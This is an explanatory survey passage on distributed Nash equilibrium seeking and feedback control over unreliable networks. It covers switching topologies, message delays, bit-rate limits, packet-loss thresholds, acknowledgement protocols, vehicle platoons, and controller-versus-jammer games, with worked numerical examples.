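Bianchi and Grammatico's first method keeps its fixed step when the network changes, and according to the paper it was the first to do so for strongly monotone games. However, the network must be connected in every round. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a row, the link between A and B works in even rounds, and the link between B and C works in odd rounds. Information from A still reaches C within three rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover this network.

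Engineers call such a network jointly connected because the links that work at some point in each time window together connect all the agents. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2024) covers these networks for games in which an agent's cost depends on its own action and a total or average of everyone's, as when the price of electricity depends on total demand. Agents then need to estimate only the aggregate, not every action, but the weights must still be balanced.

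In a related model, all the links can stop working at once for part of the time. *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Games with Intermittent Communication* (2023) assumes a strongly connected directed graph and a minimum share of time during which communication works. The minimum matters because the estimation error can grow while the links are down. For example, if the error can grow at a rate of 0.1 per second during an outage and shrinks at a rate of 0.3 per second during communication, it falls over a full cycle only if the links work more than a quarter of the time.

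The designer may also have to retune the method when the team changes. In a common continuous-time method, a gain must exceed some threshold so that the agents' estimates follow the real actions fast enough. *Adaptive Approaches for Fully Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Games* (2019) notes that this threshold may change when players join or leave, and instead lets the agents adjust their own gains. Its extension to changing networks still requires each network to be connected and to last for some minimum time.

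These conditions don't specify how long outages tend to last. Engineers often model random switching as a Markov process, in which the chance that a link recovers in the next second is the same however long it has been down. Chen, Qin and Dang (2025), in *Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking Based on Semi-Markov Switching Topologies*, argue that real links don't behave like this. Sensor nodes wear out or drain their batteries, so their failure times often follow a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of failure changes with age.

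The difference can be large even if the average outage length is the same. If outages last 10 seconds on average and are memoryless, about 0.25 percent of them exceed a minute. With a Weibull distribution that has the same average and a shape parameter of 0.5, about 3 percent do. If outages follow the Weibull distribution, a designer who fits a memoryless model to their average length would underestimate the share that exceed a minute by a factor of more than ten.

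In the semi-Markov model that Chen and colleagues use, the next network still depends only on the current one, but the time spent in each can follow a more general distribution. They prove that the average squared error of the agents' estimates goes to zero. This average is over possible switching histories, so the result does not limit how far the estimates can drift during one unusually long outage. Their agents are also vehicles with momentum, and the controller cancels the effects of gusts and unknown friction in finite time.

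In one version, the agents save bandwidth by checking at fixed intervals whether their information has changed enough to be worth sending. Silence then becomes ambiguous again, because it can mean either no news or a lost message.

### Old information and agents that don't wait

Delayed messages do arrive eventually, and whether they merely slow the agents down or prevent convergence depends on the update rule. Suppose that the tunnel robots play best responses but every report takes four extra steps to arrive. If $e_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s distance from its equilibrium position, then

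$$e_1(t+1) = 0.5\,e_2(t-4), \qquad e_2(t+1) = 0.5\,e_1(t-4)$$

The error now halves once every five steps, a factor of $0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$ per step, compared with 0.5 without delay. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 50 steps instead of 10. The robots still converge because each one passes on only half of the other's old error. If the delay varies from message to message but never exceeds $D$ steps, the largest error still halves at least every $D+1$ steps. If the delay has no limit, one robot could keep reacting to the same outdated report forever.

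Proofs for asynchronous methods often also assume that delays have a common upper limit. *An asynchronous, forward-backward, distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm* (2019) makes this assumption and lets agents update at different times with outdated values. "Generalized" means that the agents also share a constraint, such as the capacity of a power line, so one agent's choice limits what the others may do. Yi and Pavel (2018), in *Asynchronous distributed algorithms for seeking generalized Nash equilibria*, handle such constraints with fixed step sizes when messages are delayed, whether agents see all decisions or have to estimate them.

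Asynchronous algorithms let agents update without waiting for the slowest message. If a synchronous round needs 20 messages and each independently arrives on the first attempt with probability 0.9, all 20 do so only about 12 percent of the time. In *Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibria Seeking Algorithms Involving Synchronous and Asynchronous Schemes* (2024), one agent at a time starts a new computation with whatever information it has. The step size must meet the same conditions as in the synchronous version.

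Delay is more dangerous when agents use it to correct their own estimates. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange*, study games with quadratic payoffs in which each agent plays a best response to its estimates and updates them by

$$z_{i,j}(t) = z_{i,j}(t-1) + \xi\Big[\sum_{k \in \mathcal N_i}\big(z_{k,j} - z_{i,j}\big) + a_{ij}\big(x_j - z_{i,j}\big)\Big]_{t-\tau}$$

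Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of them and 0 otherwise, and $\xi$ is the learning rate. Everything in the square brackets is $\tau$ steps old, including the agent's own estimate, so an agent may keep correcting an error it has already fixed, and overshoot.

In one example, agent 1 communicates with four others, which also form a ring around it. With a learning rate of 0.08, the agents converge when information is three steps old but diverge when it is four.

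A short calculation explains the abrupt change. Suppose that, around the ring, estimates of agent 1's action are alternately too high and too low by an amount $d$. Each agent on the ring differs by $2d$ from each of its two ring neighbours, by $d$ from agent 1's own estimate and by $d$ from agent 1's reported action, so its correction is proportional to $6d$:

$$d(t) = d(t-1) - 6\,\xi\, d(t-\tau)$$

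This error dies out only if $\xi$ is below $\tfrac13 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{4\tau-2}\big)$:

| Age of the information, in steps | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.074 |

A rate of 0.08 is below the limit for three steps and above it for four. Jiang and colleagues also find numerically that rates above 1/3 fail when information is one step old.

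More links can make this method harder to tune. With 50 agents and information that is one step old, the highest workable rate is about 0.455 if the agents form a ring and 0.04 if every agent communicates with every other. The rule adds up the differences from all neighbours without averaging them, so an agent with 49 neighbours makes much larger corrections than one with two.

Jiang and colleagues assume a fixed, connected network and the same known delay for every message, and leave lost packets and asynchronous updates for future work. For delays of two steps or more, they give no simple formula for a safe rate, so the designer has to check a large matrix inequality numerically for each case. A designer who doesn't know the delay should choose the rate for the longest plausible one, although this slows convergence when the actual delay is shorter.

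### Sending fewer bits, less often

A weak radio link may carry every message but only a few bits at a time. An agent that shares estimates of $n$ agents' actions, each with $d$ components, would normally send $nd$ numbers per round. Sending only the sign of each number still takes $nd$ bits. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Logarithmic Bit Rates over Digital Channels* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only about $\log(nd)$ bits.

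One of their two methods sends only the component that has changed most since the last transmitted version, as a coarse value plus a label identifying it. For 100 agents with three-dimensional actions, the label takes 9 bits and the value a few more, compared with 300 bits to send the sign of every component. The agents also shrink the scale of the value each round, so the same few bits describe increasingly fine corrections. The error still falls exponentially, but more slowly than without this compression. In simulations, the agents needed far fewer bits in total to reach the same accuracy.

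The method assumes a fixed, connected network that delivers every message, and it would probably perform poorly if messages were lost. Each receiver reconstructs its neighbours' estimates by adding up all the corrections so far. If one correction goes missing and nobody resends it, the total stays wrong, which shifts the point at which the agents settle. An early loss does more harm than a late one because early corrections are larger. Sending full estimates each round takes many more bits, but the next message to arrive corrects the receiver's estimate.

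Agents can also save bandwidth by communicating less often. In *Decoupled SGDA for Games with Intermittent Strategy Communication* (Zindari, Yazdkhasti and colleagues, 2025), each player takes $K$ gradient steps on its own action while treating the other's last reported action as fixed, and then the players exchange their new actions. The main analysis covers two players with opposite objectives, and an extension covers more players.

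The benefit depends on how strongly the players affect each other. Zindari and colleagues define the coupling degree

$$\kappa_c = \frac{L_c}{\bar\mu}$$

where $L_c$ measures how much one player's gradient changes when the other moves, and $\bar\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the players' own objectives. If $\kappa_c$ is at most 1/4, they call the game weakly coupled. Below that threshold, the number of exchanges needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $1/(1-4\kappa_c)$ and does not depend on how difficult each player's own problem is. The standard method, which communicates after every gradient step, depends heavily on that difficulty. If each player's objective is 100 times more curved in some directions than in others and $\kappa_c = 0.1$, the respective figures are about 1.7 and 200, ignoring constant factors.

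The players must do more computation to achieve this. In the same example, the theorem requires roughly 37,000 local steps between exchanges. That may suit a robot with a fast processor and a poor radio, but not a small sensor with a slow processor.

The threshold of 1/4 is also conservative. The tunnel game has a coupling degree of 0.5 by the same measure, but it still converges if each robot fully optimizes between exchanges. Each robot then plays a best response, and the error halves each time. Above a coupling degree of 1, however, players that optimize independently for long periods can overreact to each other's old actions by more each time. When the game isn't weakly coupled, Zindari and colleagues therefore shrink the gradient steps as $K$ grows, and the proven reduction in communication disappears.

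In an appendix, they also suggest that each player predict how the other's action is changing between exchanges. This reduced communication in their simulations, even in strongly coupled games, but they have no proof that it converges.

### Choosing from a list when messages are voluntary

Gradient steps require continuous actions, so they don't work for discrete choices such as which site to cover. *Decentralized inertial best-response with voluntary and limited communication in random communication networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2022) adapts fictitious play, in which agents best-respond to how often the others have chosen each action. Each agent keeps local estimates of these frequencies, giving older actions less weight. Agents also have inertia, meaning that with some probability $\epsilon$ an agent repeats its last action instead of best-responding.

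Inertia prevents the endless cycling that can occur when all agents update at once. In the earlier game with site X worth 3, Y worth 2 and Z worth 1, suppose both robots start at X and best-respond to each other's latest action. Both leave, see that X is empty, return together, and repeat this forever. If each robot has a 30 percent chance of staying put, there is a 42 percent chance that exactly one leaves X, and the pair then reaches an equilibrium.

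The convergence theorem allows messages to be dropped or delayed, provided that if an agent repeats an action for long enough, every other agent has some positive probability of learning that action within a fixed time. In weakly acyclic games where no agent has a tie between best responses at an equilibrium, the agents then reach an equilibrium with probability 1 and stay there. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any joint action, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. This class includes potential games with finitely many actions.

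Agents can meet this condition without reporting constantly. An agent sends its frequencies to everyone if they differ moderately from its current action, which suggests that it is settling on a new action. It also contacts a particular teammate if it believes that teammate's information is out of date. It judges this from acknowledgements, assuming that any unacknowledged message didn't arrive.

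These acknowledgements avoid the difficulty in the two generals problem because no agent has to act at the same moment as another. If an acknowledgement is lost, the agent only resends its report unnecessarily. Resending also largely stops silence from being ambiguous, since an agent whose report was lost keeps resending it.

Aydın and Eksin tested the method on 20 agents that had to cover 20 targets. Each message arrived with probability 0.6 and each acknowledgement with probability 0.9. All 100 runs reached a full assignment within 120 steps. With constant communication, the agents took 21 steps on average to reach their final assignment. When they chose when to send messages, and sent only their most frequent action and its frequency, they took 46 steps on average but used 22 percent of the possible transmissions.

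The theorem gives little information about how quickly agents reach an equilibrium, because its proof allows for a path through every joint action, and 20 agents with 20 options each have about $10^{26}$ joint actions. For the voluntary rule, the link assumption also requires every pair of agents to always have a probability of communicating successfully above some fixed positive level, so a robot can't move permanently out of another's range.

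Moving robots can easily break this assumption. In *A Best-Response Algorithm With Voluntary Communication and Mobility Protocols*, Aydın and Eksin (2023) note that robots heading straight for their chosen targets may lose contact before they agree on who takes which one, and then have to turn back. In their algorithm, each robot weighs progress towards its target against the chance of getting a message through. In simulations and in experiments with wheeled robots, the teams covered their targets with fewer communication attempts than a method that communicates at every decision.

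### If the network splits for good

All of these guarantees fail if the network splits permanently into groups that can't reach each other. *Network games with dynamic players* (2019) assumes a connected network to rule out isolated agents, which would solve their own optimization problems instead of playing the game.

After a split, agents using Bianchi and Grammatico's first method keep updating, but each group gets no new information about the actions of agents outside it, so averaging only makes its members' estimates of those actions equal. If the group stays connected with balanced weights, its members settle on the average of their estimates of each outsider's action at the time of the split. They then converge to the equilibrium of a smaller game in which each outsider's action is fixed at that average, which looks like normal convergence from inside the group.

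The harm from this depends on how wrong the frozen values are, and strong monotonicity limits it. If the frozen values differ from the outsiders' true equilibrium actions by a distance $r$, the group's actions end up at most $(\ell_0/\mu)\,r$ from their own equilibrium values. The staircase game had no such bound. A split does no harm if it happens after the agents have converged and nothing else changes.

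Suppose, though, that the tunnel robots lose contact at their equilibrium positions of 3 and 6 metres, and robot 2's site then moves from 9 to 15 metres. Robot 1 doesn't know about this and stays at 3, while robot 2 moves to 9, for a combined cost of 117. With a working link, they would have moved to the new equilibrium at 5 and 10, where their combined cost is 100. If each had ignored the other after losing contact, they would have gone to their own sites, and their combined cost would have been 450.

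Frozen estimates can do more harm when agents choose from a list of options. Two groups of robots may each send a robot to the same target because each group's estimate still places the other group elsewhere. Under the voluntary rule, a robot that has changed its choice keeps trying to notify the other group, but without a working link these attempts only drain its battery.

An agent also can't tell a permanent split from a long outage. If outages are memoryless, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the outage has lasted. Under the Weibull distribution used above, the expected remaining wait grows as the outage continues, so a designer has reason to set a time limit after which agents stop relying on old estimates.

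If the network becomes connected again, agents that share full estimates converge to the equilibrium of the whole game without a restart, because Bianchi and Grammatico's convergence theorem holds from any starting point. Agents that send only compressed corrections would first have to exchange their full estimates again.

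## Feedback control over channels that lose packets at random

An agent seeking an equilibrium can usually pause while it waits for a missing message, but a machine in a feedback loop often can't, because its physical state keeps changing. For example, a robot balancing on two wheels keeps tipping while its controller waits for the next tilt reading. If packets arrive too rarely, no controller can keep the robot upright.

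The simplest model of such a machine has a single number as its state:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k + w_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the deviation from the target at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command that the motor applies, and $w_k$ is a random disturbance with variance 1. The machine is unstable if $a$ is above 1. With $a = 1.5$, an uncorrected tilt of 1 degree grows to about 7.6 degrees in five steps.

In *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007) put two unreliable links into this loop. The sensor sends measurements to the controller over one link, and the controller sends commands to the motor over the other. Each packet arrives with a fixed probability, regardless of whether earlier packets arrived.

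### When no command arrives

A motor that receives no command can apply zero, hold the last command, or follow a prediction of what the controller would have sent. Schenato and colleagues compared the first two in a simulation with $a = 1.2$, half of the commands lost and every measurement delivered. Applying zero gave a lower cost and was less sensitive to the choice of control gain. For a starting deviation of 2, an exact calculation for this example gives an expected cost of about 23 for applying zero and 37 for holding the last command, each with its best gain.

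Holding does worse here because an old command keeps acting after the deviation it was meant to correct has gone. To limit this, the controller must send weaker commands, about 0.37 times the deviation compared with 1.02 times when the motor falls back to zero. Schenato and colleagues caution that this is only one example. A robot climbing a steady slope needs almost the same torque at every step, and cutting the torque to zero would let it roll back. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) covers both options by multiplying the motor's previous command by a factor between 0 (falling back to zero) and 1 (holding).

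The third option is for the controller to put its planned commands for the next several steps into each packet, so the motor can carry them out during an outage. A drawback, according to the same 2025 paper, is that larger packets take longer to arrive and are more likely to contain errors.

### The critical arrival probability

Suppose that the sensor is exact and that a measurement arrives with probability $p$. When one arrives, the controller knows the state, and its prediction for the next step is wrong only by the new disturbance. When none arrives, the old error grows by a factor of $a$ and the new disturbance is added to it. If $P_k$ is the expected squared error of the prediction, then

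$$P_{k+1} = (1-p)\,a^2 P_k + 1$$

This stays finite only if $(1-p)a^2$ is below 1, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

For $a = 1.5$, the critical arrival probability is about 0.56. The error rises steeply as $p$ approaches it:

| Arrival probability | Long-run average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.57 | 31 |
| 0.55 | no limit |

The same threshold applies to commands if the motor applies zero input whenever a command is lost, because each loss lets the deviation grow by a factor of $a$.

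Sinopoli and colleagues proved in 2004 that a critical probability also exists for systems with many state variables, but in general they could only bound it from above and below. Mo and Sinopoli computed the exact value under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010). When commands are lost, the critical probability depends on the motors. Schenato and colleagues give the example of a two-link pendulum balanced upright by a single motor that receives 200 commands per second. Its two unstable modes grow by factors of 1.061 and 1.033 per step. With one motor, these factors multiply, so the critical probability is $1 - 1/(1.061 \times 1.033)^2$, or about 0.17.

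The change at the critical arrival probability is less sharp than the word "critical" suggests. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold depends on how one measures the error. The average absolute error stays finite as long as $(1-p)a$ is below 1, so for $a = 1.5$ an arrival probability above 0.33 is enough. At $p = 0.5$ the average squared error grows without bound, but three quarters of the time the controller has missed at most one measurement in a row, and its typical error is then no more than 1.8 times the size of a single disturbance. Rare long outages make the average infinite. A robot that falls over once its tilt passes 20 degrees will eventually meet such an outage and fall, even if $p$ is above the threshold.

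The threshold also affects where the controller should go. In simulations of the pendulum, Schenato and colleagues got better results with the controller at the motor than with a remote one, and they recommend placing it as close to the motor as possible. According to their formulas, this advice can fail on poor links. If each measurement has to cross two links to reach a controller at the motor, it arrives with probability $p^2$, so for $a = 1.5$ each link must deliver packets with probability above 0.75 instead of 0.56. A relay between the links can remove this stricter requirement by storing the latest measurement and resending it at every step.

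### What acknowledgements change

Schenato and colleagues call protocols that acknowledge commands "TCP-like" and those that don't "UDP-like", after two internet protocols. Unlike TCP, TCP-like protocols don't resend a lost command, because it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

If acknowledgements let the controller learn of each lost packet within the same step, it knows which command the motor applied, so its prediction error doesn't depend on the commands. An engineer can then design the estimator and the control rule separately despite the packet loss, and the best command is a fixed multiple of the estimated state.

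Without acknowledgements, the controller has to predict the effect of a command that may not have arrived. If commands arrive with probability $p_u$, the expected squared error increases by

$$p_u(1-p_u)\,u_k^2$$

For example, suppose the controller sends a command of $-10$ and $p_u$ is 0.8. The best prediction is that the state will shift by $-8$, but the actual shift is either $-10$ or 0, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4. A stronger command corrects more of the expected deviation but also makes the next state harder to predict. The controller has to weigh these two effects, and the best command is generally a complicated nonlinear function of the estimate.

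The loop also becomes unstable sooner. If measurements arrive with probability $p_y$ and are exact, the one-dimensional system can be stabilized without acknowledgements only if

$$a^2\,(p_y + p_u - 2p_y p_u) < p_y + p_u - p_y p_u$$

When both links have the same arrival probability, it must be above these values:

| Growth factor $a$ | With acknowledgements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
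| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

If every measurement arrives, the thresholds with and without acknowledgements are the same, because the next measurement shows whether the command got through. Acknowledgements therefore help most when both links are poor. *Optimal Control over Multiple Input Lossy Channels* (2019) proves that the best linear controller performs worse without acknowledgements, including when several motors have separate links. But Schenato and colleagues find the difference small at moderate loss rates, where they consider the simpler protocol without acknowledgements attractive.

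These results assume that acknowledgements are never lost. The acknowledgements need no confirmation, because the motor can act without knowing whether the controller received them.

### Treating the disturbance as an opponent

So far the disturbances have been random. An engineer who doesn't know their statistics can use H-infinity control instead, with the disturbance as the opponent. Moon and Başar (2015), in *Minimax control over unreliable communication channels*, extend this approach to links that lose packets. The opponent chooses the disturbance but not the losses, which remain random; an attacker who blocks packets deliberately plays a different game. In the one-dimensional case, the controller minimizes and the opponent maximizes

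$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(x_k^2 + \nu_k u_k^2 - \gamma^2 w_k^2\big)\Big]$$

where $\nu_k$ is 1 if the command arrives and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $\gamma$ sets the permitted amplification of disturbances, so a smaller $\gamma$ is a stricter demand.

The stricter the demand, the fewer losses the loop can tolerate. Moon (2015), in *Control and Estimation with Limited Information*, plots this relationship for a system with $a = 2$. Solving the same equations for exact measurements that always arrive, with acknowledged commands, gives:

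| Permitted amplification $\gamma$ | Commands must arrive with probability above |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.91 |

A loose bound requires little extra link reliability, but each further tightening requires a larger increase. No controller can meet a bound below about 2.24, even with perfect links. In *Minimax Control of MIMO Systems over Multiple TCP-like Lossy Networks* (2014), Moon and Başar find the same trade-off in a chemical reactor model with two command links. The set of workable arrival probabilities shrinks as they tighten the bound.

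Acknowledgements no longer allow separate design in this game. The controller doesn't act on the most likely state $\bar x$ but on a more pessimistic one:

$$\hat x = \frac{\bar x}{1 - \Sigma Z/\gamma^2}$$

The estimator supplies $\Sigma$, which measures the uncertainty about the state, and the control design supplies $Z$, which measures how heavily a deviation is penalized. If $\Sigma Z$ is a fifth of $\gamma^2$, the controller acts as if the deviation were 25 percent larger than estimated. As $\gamma$ grows, this correction shrinks to zero and the controller approaches the ordinary one.

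The guarantee requires $\Sigma Z$ to stay below $\gamma^2$ at all times, but $\Sigma$ grows with every missed measurement. If losses are independent, an outage of any given length will eventually occur, so the condition must fail at some point for an unstable machine that runs forever with unreliable measurements. The guarantee is more meaningful for a short mission, or for a channel with a known longest outage.

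The more cautious minimax controller can still help in practice. Moon simulated the two-link pendulum with 80 percent of commands and 90 percent of measurements arriving. With $\gamma = 20$, the minimax controller kept the pendulum steadier than the ordinary controller did under both random and regularly oscillating disturbances.

### A local and a remote controller

Two controllers sometimes act on the same machine, such as when a robot steers itself while a base station pulls it on a cable. *Optimal Local and Remote Controllers with Unreliable Communication* (Ouyang, Asghari and Nayyar, 2016) studies two such controllers that share one cost function. The local controller measures the exact state and sends it to the remote controller over a link that loses packets at random. The remote controller sends back what it received and which command it chose over a perfect return link.

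Problems like this are usually hard, because one controller might use its actions to signal to the other. The solution starts from the information that both controllers have. From it, each computes the same common estimate $\hat x$, and the optimal commands are

$$u^R = -K_R\,\hat x, \qquad u^L = -K_L\,\hat x - G\,(x - \hat x)$$

The remote controller bases its command on the common estimate $\hat x$. The local controller applies its own planned command for that estimate, plus a correction for the difference between the estimate and the true state. When a packet arrives, $\hat x$ is set to the true state. When a packet is lost, both controllers update $\hat x$ using the model and the two planned commands, without the correction. Since the losses don't depend on the state, a lost packet gives the remote controller no further information.

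Suppose that the robot's deviation changes by $u^L + u^R$ in one step, and that the team minimizes the square of the final deviation plus the squares of both commands. If both controllers knew that the deviation was 6, each would apply $-2$. If the common estimate is 6 but the true deviation is 8, the remote controller still applies $-2$. The local controller applies $-3$, which is its planned $-2$ plus a correction of $-1$ to offset half the difference between 8 and 6. The true deviation falls to 3, while the common estimate falls to 2.

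The local controller therefore needs the estimate even though it observes the exact state, because otherwise it couldn't tell how large an input the remote controller was about to apply. The two robots choosing between sites had the same problem, since each had to know the other's action, and here the perfect return link solves it.

*Optimal Local and Remote Controllers with Unreliable Uplink Channels* (2016) extends the result to several machines, each with its own local controller. Each machine's local command depends on its own true state and on the common estimates for all the machines. *Optimal local and remote controllers with unreliable uplink channels* (2019) gives a more elementary proof. Both papers still assume a perfect return link. That may be reasonable for a base station with a powerful transmitter and robots with weak ones, but not for a group of identical robots.

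### Larger teams

With very many agents, tracking a common estimate for each one is impractical. In *Discrete-time LQG mean field games with unreliable communication*, Moon and Basar (2014) consider agents that each have their own lossy feedback loop and whose costs depend on one another only through a group average. In a large group, one agent barely affects this average, so each agent can treat it as given and use a control rule based only on local information. Packets lost in one agent's loop therefore have little effect on the others.

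A formation of robots depends much more on individual links. To hold a rigid shape on flat ground, $n$ robots have to maintain at least $2n-3$ distances between pairs, which is nine for six robots. If they maintain exactly nine and lose one, the formation can bend. Seshadhri and Ayyagari (2015), in *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links*, estimate the missing value. Their robots exchange relative positions, including direction, which can be added up along a chain of working links. Five links that connect all six robots are then enough to recover every relative position, although the measurement errors also add up.

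In the paper's simulations with one failed link, the robots lost formation when they replaced the missing data with zero or the previous value, but stayed in formation when they used the estimates. This is weak evidence for real teams because the simulations are small and the paper leaves finding the highest tolerable loss rate to future work.

### Losses that come in bursts

Almost all of these results assume that packet losses are independent, which Schenato and colleagues call an idealization that keeps the mathematics tractable. On a real radio link, losses can be correlated because a wall or a passing vehicle can block many packets in a row.

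Suppose that after a lost packet, the next one arrives with probability $r$, regardless of how long the outage has lasted. The chance that an outage continues for another $n$ steps is $(1-r)^n$, while the squared error grows by $a^{2n}$. The average squared error is therefore finite only if

$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

This is the earlier threshold, now applied to the probability of recovery instead of the overall arrival rate. For example, if $a = 1.5$ and a link delivers 95 percent of packets but has outages that last four packets on average, then $r$ is 0.25, well below the required 0.56, and the average squared error grows without bound. A link that loses 40 percent of its packets independently would keep that error finite. An engineer who compares links only by counting lost packets could easily choose the wrong one.

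Bursts also make it less useful to send packets more often. If a machine's error grows by a factor of 1.5 in a tenth of a second, it grows by a factor of only about 1.22 in half that time. Doubling the packet rate therefore lowers the critical probability from 0.56 to 0.33 if the losses are independent. But if a wall blocks the link for half a second, the controller misses ten packets instead of five and is no better off.

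The 2025 paper on Markovian channels replaces independent losses with a channel that moves between better and worse conditions. The controller can observe these conditions and use different gains when the channel is poor. This covers bursts of losses that follow a known pattern, but not losses that depend on the commands, such as when a robot's own route takes it behind a rock.

In a team, losses can also be correlated between agents. The argument for large groups relies on individual losses averaging out, so it would fail if a single source of interference blocked every robot's communication at once.

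### A platoon that loses its radio

Vehicle platoons must cope with long outages at high speed. In ordinary adaptive cruise control, a car uses radar to measure its distance from the car ahead and their relative speed. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also transmits its intended acceleration by radio, so the follower can react before its radar detects any change. The radio message reports another agent's action, while the radar measures only the effects of that action.

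The aim is string stability, meaning a disturbance such as brief braking shrinks as it passes from car to car. Without it, light braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. Each car follows the one ahead by a set time gap, so its following distance is proportional to its speed. String stability requires a minimum time gap, which depends on how early the car can react.

Ploeg and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, design a fallback for persistent packet loss. The follower estimates the acceleration of the car ahead from its own radar readings and uses this in place of the radio message. They report these minimum time gaps:

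| Information about the car ahead | Minimum time gap | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and radio | 0.25 s | 7 m |
| Radar with estimated acceleration | 1.23 s | 34 m |
| Radar only | 3.16 s | 88 m |

The estimate eliminates about two thirds of the extra distance needed when the radio fails. It can't fully replace the message, because the radar detects an acceleration only after the car's motion has begun to change, and filtering out the radar's noise weakens and delays the estimate.

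With radar alone, if the controller accelerates by $k_p$ for each metre of error in the gap, slow disturbances shrink only if the time gap is at least $\sqrt{2/k_p}$. For $k_p = 0.2$, this is 3.16 seconds. A larger $k_p$ would allow a shorter gap but make the ride less comfortable.

In simulations and road tests, the fallback gave noticeably better string stability than ordinary adaptive cruise control. But switching controllers doesn't move the cars apart. A car following at 7 metres when the radio fails needs to widen its gap by another 27 metres, which takes about 14 seconds if it drops back at 2 metres per second. Until then, the cars are too close together to follow without the radio data, and each may brake harder than the one ahead. Dropping back sooner shortens this period, but a car that does so after every brief outage gives up much of the benefit of driving close together.

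## Link failure as the move of an opponent

Random-loss models assume that message losses don't depend on what the agents are doing. A jammer, an opponent that chooses when or where to block links, can wait until a robot is badly off balance and then block the next command. Engineers also use jammer models when nobody is attacking, because a design that survives the worst pattern of failures does so whether a jammer, a wall, or a faulty radio causes it.

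Such a design needs a limit on the opponent, usually called a budget, because no remote controller can stabilize an unstable machine if a jammer blocks every message forever. The models also differ in what the jammer can see, whether the agents notice the attack, and whether some links are safe.

### A jammer with a few blocks

Gupta, Langbort and Başar introduced a basic version of this game in *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2010). A controller sends one command to a machine at each of $N$ steps, and the jammer can block only a limited number of them. The game is zero-sum, so the jammer gains whatever the controller loses. In *Control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2011), Gupta lets both players see the machine's full state and remember the past. The jammer can therefore block commands but not measurements.

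The solution is a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own:

$$J(\mu^*, \nu) \;\le\; J(\mu^*, \nu^*) \;\le\; J(\mu, \nu^*)$$

Here $J$ is the controller's expected cost, $\mu$ is the controller's strategy and $\nu$ is the jammer's. The middle term is the value of the game, the cost when both play their best. The jammer's best strategy is a threshold rule. As Gupta, Langbort and Başar summarize it in *One-Stage Control Over an Adversarial Channel with Finite Codelength*, the jammer blocks a command only if the state is above a level that depends on the time step and on its earlier blocks.

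A simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. Take the earlier one-dimensional machine, whose deviation $x_k$ grows by a factor of $a$ per step and then shifts by a random disturbance with variance 1, here normally distributed. The cost is the sum of the squared deviations after each step, commands are free, and the motor applies zero if a command is missing. The controller's best command is always $-a x_k$, which cancels the deviation. Blocking that command adds $a^2 x_k^2$ to the cost, so a jammer with a single block wants to use it on the largest deviation. But it has to decide at each step without knowing the later disturbances, like a seller who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. It should block if $x_k^2$ is above $c_n$, where $n$ is the number of commands left and

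$$c_1 = 0, \qquad c_{n+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(w^2,\, c_n)\big]$$

with $w$ standing for one disturbance.

| Commands left | Block if the deviation is larger than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.75 |

The threshold falls as the game nears its end because the jammer has fewer chances left to find a better command to block. It also depends on how many blocks remain, because a jammer with two blocks and two commands left has no reason to save either block.

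If the machine starts with no deviation, the value of the game is $N + a^2 c_N$. With ten commands and $a = 1.5$, that is about 16.9, compared with 10 if every command arrives and about 12 if one is lost at a random step. The jammer's well-timed block does more than three times as much damage as a random loss. In this version, the controller can't do anything about it because it sends the same commands with or without a jammer, so solving the game only lets the engineer predict the damage.

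### What the jammer sees and what it gives away

Ugrinovskii and Langbort (2017) point out in *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* that a jammer following a threshold rule reveals itself, because a controller that observes this regular behaviour can be certain that it is under attack. They study a jammer that hides by imitating an ordinary bad link. It chooses among several link conditions with different loss rates, for instance by rerouting packets along a worse path, rather than blocking packets directly. Whether each packet gets through is then random. The jammer sees the state, the current link condition and the command. It has no fixed number of blocks but is penalized for its actions.

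Ugrinovskii and Langbort derive conditions under which the jammer's best strategy, even in a one-step game, is to choose at random between two actions. The controller's best reply is to act as if it were using a lossy link whose loss rate the jammer has set. A controller that doesn't know about the attack doesn't know that rate, so it will probably do worse than the value of the game. An engineer who quotes the value as a guarantee assumes that the controller knows the rate.

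The jammer in *A dynamic transmitter-jammer game with asymmetric information* (2012) is less well informed. It can detect a transmission but can't see the value being sent, and it can block only a limited number of times. The transmitter's best strategy uses a threshold, and under certain conditions the jammer randomizes.

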